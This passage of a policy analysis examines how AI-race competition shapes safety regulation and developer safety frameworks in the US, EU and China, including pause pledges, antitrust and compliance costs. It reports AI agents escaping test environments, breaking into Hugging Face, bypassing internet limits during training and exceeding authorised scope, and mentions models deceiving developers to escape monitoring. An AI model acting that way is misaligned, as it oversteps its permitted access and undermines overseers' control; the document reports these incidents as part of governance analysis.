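The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, is also voluntary. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor could make it harder for a company to cut a test short. But a signatory that drops its auditor during a race breaks no law, and the accord does not bind competitors that didn't sign.

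### Europe postpones its rules for high-risk uses

Besides its duties for general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. In July 2026 an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

| High-risk duties | Original start | New start | Delay |
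|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The Omnibus also tightened the Act in one respect. From December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

The European Commission cited both competitiveness and a practical problem when it proposed the delay in November 2025. The Omnibus was part of a wider effort to simplify EU law so that European companies could grow, and the Commission had announced earlier that year that it wanted the EU to become a global leader in AI. The practical problem was that the European standards bodies had not finished writing the detailed technical standards that companies were meant to follow to show compliance. Without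 these standards, a firm selling hiring software would have had to guess what the Act means by, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

The missing standards could justify a delay even if Europe had no rivals. They explain less of the wider push for simplification, which clearly reflects the Commission's worry about competitiveness.

That worry is different from fear of losing the frontier race. The Omnibus left the safety duties for the most powerful models in place, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them six days after the Omnibus took effect. A legislature afraid of falling behind at the frontier would probably have relaxed those duties first. But they mostly bind American and Chinese developers, while the high-risk rules apply to thousands of European banks, manufacturers and software firms. The EU thus postponed the duties that cost its own companies most. The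 Omnibus barely changed how much testing frontier developers can cut when a rival speeds up.

Britain has no frontier AI law. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no such bill. Competition may have contributed to this, but no bill ever appeared, so there is no earlier text to compare for evidence of its effect.

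### China checks models before release

The ITIF complaint that Chinese companies face "no comparable burden at home" is hard to reconcile with Chinese law. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The output must respect "core socialist values", and a service that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before launch. The company tests its own system and submits the results, but officials can delay the launch until they are satisfied, a power that no American federal law gives the government over new models.

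The regulator's draft that April was stricter. According to Abiri, it would have required every service to get a licence in advance and made companies guarantee that generated content was true and accurate. The final version dropped both requirements and kept the political ones. Reuters called it "far less onerous" than the draft and reported that Beijing wanted to support the industry.

Competition is a plausible reason for the change. Xi Jinping told officials as early as 2018 to seize the high ground in core AI technologies, and the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that lenient rules may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over Western ones. But Abiri cautions that Beijing's deliberations are closed, so scholars have to infer motives from speeches and successive drafts. A simpler explanation for dropping the accuracy requirement is that no language model could have met it,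 so keeping it would have ruled out chatbots altogether.

China's filing system probably absorbs competitive pressure well for the checks it requires, because a company in a hurry can't skip the filing and its domestic competitors must file too. However, the checks concentrate on content that the Communist Party considers dangerous, so a model could pass them and still help someone make a biological weapon. The measures also apply only to services offered to the public, so a laboratory can use an unfiled model internally, for instance to build its next model.

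The claim that China races without rules is therefore wrong, although Chinese law does little to stop developers from cutting their work on catastrophic risks. People who cite China to argue against American safety testing usually say that any delay at home helps Chinese developers, but the filing system shows that the Chinese government will also accept some delay when it cares about the result.

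### Is a short lead worth the rules?

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the policy of giving up oversight to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters expect to win first and make the rules afterwards. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if three things are true:

1. A burst of unregulated speed produces a lead that lasts.
2. Safety rules slow developers enough to matter.
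3. Reaching the frontier first adds more to a country's security than hasty, lightly governed release takes away.

Abiri cites figures from Stanford's AI Index on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted almost twelve times as much private investment. Knowledge spreads through published research, open-weight models, stolen secrets and staff who change jobs.

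On the second point, Abiri argues that clear rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty, although much of the supporting research is about pollution. The third point matters most to the argument. Without oversight, Abiri expects more cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. Abiri uses the term "mutually assured deregulation" because if every state deregulates for fear of the others, they all become less safe.

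Abiri argues that a state which abandons its safeguards harms its own security even if its rival does the same. This claim goes further than most of the game theory supports. If it is right, the United States should keep its safeguards without waiting for China to do the same.

Supporters of light regulation can accept that leads are short and still object. Epoch AI's figure of an average seven-month lag since 2023 suggests that the American lead has persisted, even though rivals soon match each model. Some of the convergence that Abiri cites comes from tests on which the best models were already near the maximum score, so the gap had to shrink. A few months can also be valuable. If the first model that can find thousands of software vulnerabilities is American, American companies have time to repair their software before an adversary has a similar tool. A small lead might even grow if AI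 systems begin to build their own successors.

Under those conditions, a rule that causes delay could lose the lead. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants binding rules, shares part of this concern. In a post on 30 November 2026, described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he rejected a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also suggested making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. If Chinese developers carried on at full speed, one such wait would use up less than half of a seven-month lead, but three in a row would take six to nine months, enough to use up most or all of it.

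If American developers wait, their lead might shrink by less than the length of the wait. Abiri's evidence on the spread of knowledge implies that Chinese developers catch up partly by learning from American models, so a slower leader would give them less to copy. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, but it probably matters more to the race argument than how fast the gap closed in 2024.

The reply is strongest against long delays that only American developers face, and weak against duties that take little time. A lead of several months can't justify removing whistleblower protections, as New York did, or refusing to require incident reports. The reply also doesn't address Abiri's third point, that building a system first may not help if the leader releases it in an unsafe state or a rival steals it.

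### After the incidents of summer 2026

The push for binding federal rules began before AI agents escaped their test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and undergo an outside audit every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models.

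The draft would have required outside audits, which California and New York do not, so in that respect it was stronger than the state laws it would have displaced. A federal minimum that covers every large American developer would also leave fewer gaps than a few state laws. But both the audits and the limits on the states would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Software trade groups backed the draft, while trade unions and consumer groups opposed it. Hendrix (2026) reported in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that leading Democrats on a House AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

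Obernolte and Trahan turned the safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July. That week the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken out during a test. "This is exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors," the Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin said in *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, published by Trahan's office. In the same statement she used the race argument to support safety rules, saying that America needed guardrails as well as innovation "to stay ahead of our adversaries".

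The bill's main duties were already in the June draft, so the breakout can't have caused the bill, but it gave the sponsors a reason for urgency. In an August statement archived by Capitol Releases, they called on Congress to act "before the next major incident". By then they had narrowed the bill's preemption after seven weeks of consultation, and the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had criticised the June draft, supported the new version. ARI, which campaigns for AI safeguards, still objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

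By mid-September no part of the package had reached the House floor. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The elections of 3 November changed who would write the next version of the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats' majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trahan was reworking the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require more incident reports, and add disclosure and audits where AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

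The two new safety provisions appear to respond to the summer's incidents, in which systems acted in ways their developers had not authorised. The retreat on preemption is simpler to explain, because Trahan needed Obernolte less once her party had won the House, and Democrats had disliked that part of the bill from the start.

Other proposals range from modest duties to an outright ban:

- **Federal duties in place of state ones.** Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, would make large frontier developers manage catastrophic risks and report to the Department of Homeland Security. According to a summary from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, her bill would also displace state laws on those risks.
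- **Tests that can block a release.** Amodei's November outline includes independent safety testing, with government power to stop unsafe models.
- **Licences.** Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, has published a framework under which AI companies would need a federal charter, and high-risk systems would need approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that it is not yet a bill.
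- **A ban.** Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed to outlaw AI that is too powerful for people to control.

A cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has also formed in the House, with more than two dozen members. It plans to investigate whenever an AI system malfunctions.

It is uncertain how far the incidents moved public opinion. In an Annenberg survey from earlier in 2026, 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, already thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. More than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, but the question doesn't separate fear of escaped agents from anger about local data centres. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites a finding more directly relevant to the race, that four in five Americans, including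 almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development.

Public support may not be enough to pass binding rules, because Trump opposes them and overriding his veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, a bill would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Getting past a filibuster takes only 60 Senate votes, so four Republicans would be enough. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that the veto threat should push Congress towards light regulation. Wiblin, who wants strong rules, fears that a bill that could win two-thirds of each chamber would be too watered down to be much use.

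He is more hopeful about narrow measures that both parties already support, such as requiring developers to protect their models from theft. Congress could also attach safety rules to bills the president can hardly refuse to sign, as members are trying to do with chip controls in the defence bill. The wish to beat China helps both approaches, but it helps much less with a rule that makes American developers wait.

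States face no such veto. After the November elections, Democrats hold 30 governorships and have gained full control of six more state governments. If those states copy Illinois, they will add to the state laws that the White House's December order was meant to stop, and developers will face more outside audits.

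## Safety policies that developers write and the law enforces

California's SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, a policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold, and penalises the developer for breaking it. The law sets no minimum level of safety, so the developer decides what to commit to in its framework.

Legislators had reasons to let developers write the safety policies that the law enforces. Nobody knows which safety tests will still be useful in two years, and most leading developers already had safety frameworks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these frameworks became a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The drawback is that a company under competitive pressure can rewrite the rules it has to follow.

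### A duty to follow one's own rules

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including capability thresholds, outside evaluators and the risks of models used only inside the company. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new text "and a justification for that modification within 30 days", but the section sets no standard for the quality of the justification.

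Under California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. A company with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The total fine could be larger if a court counted each skipped test as a separate violation.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice also write their own frameworks, but the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* limits what those frameworks can contain.

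| Point | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The developer's approach to ten listed matters | A "state-of-the-art" framework, with measurable risk tiers and a justification of how much risk is acceptable |
| Following it | Fines for a breach | The developer reviews its own adherence at least once a year and records any lapses |
| Changing it | Allowed at any time | Allowed, if the new version is still "at least state-of-the-art" |
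| Giving reasons | Published within 30 days | A changelog of how and why the text changed, with an unredacted copy to the AI Office within five business days |
| Releasing a model | The developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments by launch day | The developer proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin |

The European standard depends partly on industry practice. If every leading developer dropped a costly test in the same year, the AI Office would find it harder to argue that the test was still part of the state of the art. That argument would be much easier if even one developer kept the test, so one careful company can help keep the standard from dropping for its rivals.

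### How a framework gives way

Take the developer from the earlier example, which plans ten weeks of testing and wants to cut them to four when a competitor announces a launch date. If its framework promises ten weeks, it can still make the cut legally in California:

1. **It amends the framework to promise four weeks.** SB 53 gives no official the power to refuse an amendment. In Europe, the AI Office could object that the new text falls below the state of the art.
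2. **It publishes the new text and a reason, such as the competitor's launch.** The attorney general can sue if the reason is missing or late, or if the developer has misled the public about its risks, but not because the reason is weak.
3. **It tests for four weeks and releases the model.** It has complied with the amended framework, so the attorney general has no breach to punish. The European Commission could restrict the model's sale in the EU if it found that the developer had not dealt with the risks.
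4. **An outside auditor reviews its conduct.** Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but the model may have been on sale for months by then. An auditor who checked only whether the developer had followed its own framework would find nothing wrong.

Testing falls by six weeks, as it would have without the law, so the law has absorbed none of the competitive pressure. It absorbs some only if the developer would rather keep testing than publicly explain why it stopped. The 30-day limit for publishing that explanation weakens this incentive, because the developer can wait until a typical leading model has spent more than half its time in the lead. However, SB 53 doesn't specify when an amendment to a safety policy takes effect, and the attorney general could argue that the old policy binds the developer until it publishes the new one.

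A legislature could close part of this gap by requiring, say, 60 days' notice before a weaker promise takes effect. The ten weeks would then still bind a developer that wanted to launch next month. Developers would probably respond by promising less from the start.

Voluntary safety policies can change often. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. According to Anthropic, one set of evaluations in the first year ran three days past the policy's three-month limit, and the next version extended the limit to six months so that staff would not have to rush. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it put under its stricter security standard, the company narrowed that standard to exclude insiders trying to steal a model. Anthropic had a technical reason for each change, and neither change proves that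 a rival's progress caused it. Other changes made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, the company let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, demand outside reviews of its risk reports.

A developer's most ambitious promises may also be outside the framework that the law enforces. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework as its legal document and kept the RSP voluntary. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a similar document, the Frontier Governance Framework, for SB 53 and the EU Code. It kept its older Preparedness Framework as the basis for its internal practices, including those that go beyond the law.

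A court may not accept the separation between a developer's voluntary policy and its compliance document. SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, which might include the voluntary policy. The law also bans developers from making false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that claimed to follow its voluntary policy while secretly skipping tests could therefore break the law even if it had followed its compliance document.

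### What the frameworks say about competitors

A competitor clause in a developer's safety framework lets the developer relax its safeguards if rivals go ahead without them. The developer doesn't have to amend the framework to do this, because the framework already allows the change.

| Developer | Trigger | What the developer may do or promises to do | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its own requirements | It must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stay more protective than the rival |
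| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | May decide not to adopt its own | No comparable list of conditions |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its close competitors have strong safeguards | Promises to delay a model until it is safe enough | Applies only to "highly capable" models |

The first clause uses OpenAI's wording, and the second uses wording from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Anthropic's clause works in the opposite direction, with the company promising to be more careful when its rivals are careful.

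Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause when it appeared. The clause sets stricter conditions than Google DeepMind's, but it still lets OpenAI lower its safeguards almost to the level of a careless rival's. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 80 and a new rival at 40. OpenAI could drop to 41 and still be more protective than the rival. The condition on overall risk is meant to prevent this, but it is weaker than it appears.

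Marginal risk is the extra danger from one developer's model given what others have already released. Judging models by it can miss danger that developers create together. Suppose either of two unguarded models would give the same group of terrorists a 10% chance of building a weapon. Once one is available, the second adds nothing to the risk. Each developer can then truthfully say that its own release makes no difference, although the terrorists would have had no help from AI if both developers had kept their safeguards.

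Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI planned to revise its safety rules, so the clause in those rules may change.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in 2023, committed the company to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

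The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the fullest explanation. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. This resembles the earlier example in which a strict minimum on the home developer alone let a reckless rival win more often. But the policy concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", and Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected to be under pressure later.

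The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Once AI can do the work of Anthropic's entire research staff, or doubles the pace of AI progress, the company recommends that developers be able to show that even attackers backed by the strongest states could not steal or misuse their models to cause a catastrophe. At that stage, Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and have an outside expert review its risk report, but it does not unconditionally promise to reach the level it recommends.

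Some promises to delay remain for these "highly capable" models:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case for safety, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.
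- **A competitor finds a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar cost, it will try to match it, but it won't necessarily delay.

None of these promises covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when competitive pressure is strongest. The first promise lapses when a rival catches up, much as the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model is only as careful as its lead allows. The second can fail because of a single careless company, possibly in a country where Anthropic cannot find out what safeguards exist.

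Anthropic added some checks to its policy. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the risk report must compare the company's safeguards with its competitors', and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. The company also says it would strongly consider pausing even where the policy doesn't require it.

Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, thinks that specific commitments were a mistake from the beginning and prefers public goals. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the rewrite as a question of trust, because Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky's case is stronger if Anthropic would have broken the old promise at the first real test anyway. But an unconditional promise also gives rivals less reason to hurry if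 they believe that the leader will stop at a known point, and few of them will now plan on Anthropic stopping.

Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote that the law would prevent developers from abandoning their commitments "quietly" as competition intensified. Two months later, it openly gave up its own best-known commitment and published its reasons. Judging by its revenue that summer, Anthropic lost few customers over the publicity. Revenue might have grown even faster without the change, but there is little sign that having to publish a reason would deter a developer from weakening its framework.

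### Pauses that no law ordered

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work a few months after Anthropic said it could not promise to pause alone. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then stopped some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. After similar break-ins by its own models, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

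SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and other harm only if it comes from a catastrophe with more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage. It also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

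The summer pauses suggest that the leaders had at least a few weeks to spare. Two weeks is less than a third of the time a typical leading model stays in the lead. The pauses don't seem to have delayed either company's releases much. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest run, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after it disclosed its pause. Pausing was also less of a competitive disadvantage than usual that summer because the two main rivals had similar problems at about the same time.

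OpenAI's next pause is better evidence, because the company held a model back while a rival was ahead. On 20 September, one of its agents got round the limits on its internet access during training, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 a few days earlier, and by the end of the month that model led the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

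It had selfish reasons to do so. Few customers want an agent that ignores its instructions, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits or a harsher law. Both companies paused in response to visible failures, which give a company much more reason to stop than a forecast that its next model might be dangerous. Their pauses also lasted weeks, whereas securing a model against the strongest states could take many months. So Anthropic may be right to worry about pausing alone for a long time, even though both companies managed short pauses.

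### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

Developers could avoid pausing alone by agreeing to pause together, but competition law makes them wary. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors simply agree to produce less or launch later, courts may find the agreement illegal without considering its benefits. The penalties include prison for executives, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

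Safety motives are a weak defence under competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that the law did not allow competitors to decide that competition itself was unsafe. European law is more flexible because it exempts some agreements whose benefits reach consumers, but companies must judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify, and they face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover if they are wrong.

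Antitrust authorities have reason to be suspicious of companies that slow a technology together. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. An agreement between AI developers could likewise hold back safety work if its members used it to avoid competing on safeguards.

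Fear of competition law may still be exaggerated. A developer can pause alone without breaking that law, and it can copy a rival's published safeguards if the two have made no agreement. Competitors can usually write common testing standards, and American law protects their right to lobby together for a statute. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors uses this freedom, since it offers cooperation without a contract. An agreement on when to train or release models would slow a race most directly, but it also carries the greatest legal risk.

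The US government could reduce or remove the antitrust risk in several ways. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, though customers can still sue. The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims over voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises for national defence. Officials used it to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Congress could also exempt cooperation on AI safety from antitrust law.

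An antitrust exemption would let developers make enforceable agreements to pause. Courts don't enforce illegal contracts, so a developer that broke a secret promise to pause could not be sued for it. A lawful agreement could include penalties large enough to make cheating unprofitable. The exemption would have to be narrow, with a public supervisor and no discussion of prices, or leading developers could use it to keep newcomers out.

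Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposes three steps: independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

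Evaluators on site could notice a shortened test before release, which a yearly auditor could not. But a company that invites them in can send them away unless a law or an enforceable contract prevents it. The second step can include agreed release dates only if a government at least tolerates them, and the third requires governments to negotiate with each other. The voluntary White House accord that followed in September leaves the pace to the companies.

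Not all developers want to slow down. ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, even though Meta had delayed one of its own models. If the law only permitted developers to coordinate a slowdown, Meta could stay out, which would give the others a reason to leave. A statute that made every frontier developer wait would bind Meta too, without requiring the companies to agree.

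## What compliance costs and who bears it

Laws that delay all frontier developers cost them revenue, and even laws that only require documents make them pay lawyers and testers. A cost that is tiny relative to a developer's budget barely changes its position in the race, but one that falls mainly on a single competitor may push it to save money or time elsewhere, including on safety. Most published figures on compliance costs are forecasts, because the main AI laws are too new for companies to have reported what they spend.

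### Estimates for the AI Act

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, which calculated in 2021 that the AI Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. The center assumed that compliance adds 17% to the cost of an AI system, a figure it took from a study that the Brussels research institute CEPS had led for the European Commission. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), CEPS replied that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which it assumed to be a tenth of the total, and only to companies that did none of the required work already. The first correction alone reduces the estimate from €30 billion to about €3 billion.

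The two sides also disagreed about quality management systems, the procedures by which a company checks its own products. CEPS estimated that a new one costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's study, included this cost. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left it out because most companies making AI already had such a system. Each side could be right about some companies, since a medical-device manufacturer would pay little extra, while a start-up selling its first hiring tool might pay the full amount.

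The European Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €10,000 for a company that sells a high-risk system and follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. It put the total across the EU at €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. These estimates don't cover frontier models, because the Commission's original proposal had no duties for general-purpose models.

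The closest estimate for frontier developers is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules. It estimates the cost of complying with a European Parliament draft that the non-profit considered the toughest version under negotiation. The estimate includes five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for at least three months, an outside evaluation that the model fails the first time, and documentation with a quality management system. The third column below shows the total for these items.

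| Operations used in training | Investment per model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| About 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

These shares understate the relative cost of compliance, because the investment includes chips that the developer can reuse for later models. Counting only a tenth of that investment toward GPT-4 would raise its compliance share to about 2%. That is still small, but the estimate covers only wages and fees. It allows four to five months for internal evaluations of a frontier model and leaves out the sales a developer would lose if it had to hold back the model for that long.

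### What the Omnibus was supposed to save

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated that the Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act would save €297 million to €433 million a year, nearly all of it from two changes.

| Proposed change | How staff calculated the saving | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for technical standards before applying the high-risk rules | 34% of €200 million to €600 million | €68 million to €204 million |
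| Drop companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI | €1,000 for each of 222,750 companies | €223 million |
| Lighter documentation, fewer registrations and central supervision | Separate sums for each | About €6 million |

The €1,000 per company is the staff's guess, and it accounts for at least half of the total. The 34% comes from a survey of companies that had volunteered to comply early. Without technical standards, 20% expected their costs to rise by over 80%, 13% expected a rise of 50% to 80%, and 27% expected 20% to 50%. The rest gave no figure. With the midpoint of each range and 80% for the top group, the average is 34% only if the companies that gave no figure count as zero. If they are left out, it is 57%. Judging by the percentages, the survey could have covered as few as 15 companies.

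The first saving lasts only until the standards arrive, though the staff listed it as recurring. The larger figure in the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), a saving of up to €5 billion by 2029, covers the whole digital package, including rules on data and cookies. Frontier developers save little on their frontier work, because their safety duties stayed in place.

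### Estimates for the American state laws

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, gave New York's RAISE Act bill to leading language models and asked them to estimate how many hours compliance would take. The estimates in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $400 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to $1.1 million. He used the June 2025 text, which still required the outside audits that New York later dropped, so complying with the law as signed should cost less than these estimates imply.

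Asking language models to estimate compliance costs is unreliable. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, tried it on a proposed federal rule that would have made developers of advanced models report to the Commerce Department. Officials expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours for the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart concludes that official estimates are probably too low, and industry groups said the same of this one. But a language model has no records of the cost of complying with a new rule, so its answer is closer to an informed guess than to a measurement. Official estimates are unreliable too. A 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more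 than 12 million hours.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for how outsiders should assess developers, gives the closest available estimates for the cost of Illinois's yearly audits. Its rough figures are $300,000 to $600,000 for the most basic audit, $1 million or more for a more thorough one, and several million dollars a year for one with continuous access to the developer's systems. Illinois asks auditors to check whether a developer has followed its own framework, which would probably cost an amount near the lower end.

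These laws add less than the full cost of compliance because developers already did some of the required work. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a developer meets SB 53's duty to publish a transparency report if its system cards (the reports that companies publish with new models) already include the required information.

### Who feels a fixed cost

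The Future Society estimates that compliance costs only 1.7 times as much for a model trained with a hundred times more computing power. A small developer's safety framework has to cover much the same risks as a large developer's, and an auditor has to read both. Because these costs are nearly fixed, they take up a larger share of a smaller firm's resources.

Suppose a law costs every developer $10 million a year, more than any of the American estimates above would suggest for a single law. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, but 10% for one with $100 million. The smaller developer could be spending less than $10 million on safety research. It might cover the cost by cutting safety work that the law doesn't require, which the larger developer wouldn't need to do.

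California, New York and Illinois limit this problem by placing their heaviest duties only on frontier developers with more than about $500 million in annual revenue. According to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, the revenue of affiliated companies counts too, so a large company can't avoid these duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the New York law doesn't cover companies that only use or build on someone else's model.

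| Annual revenue | Share taken by $10 million, no threshold | Share taken, $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | 0% |
| $490 million | 2.0% | 0% |
| $510 million | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |
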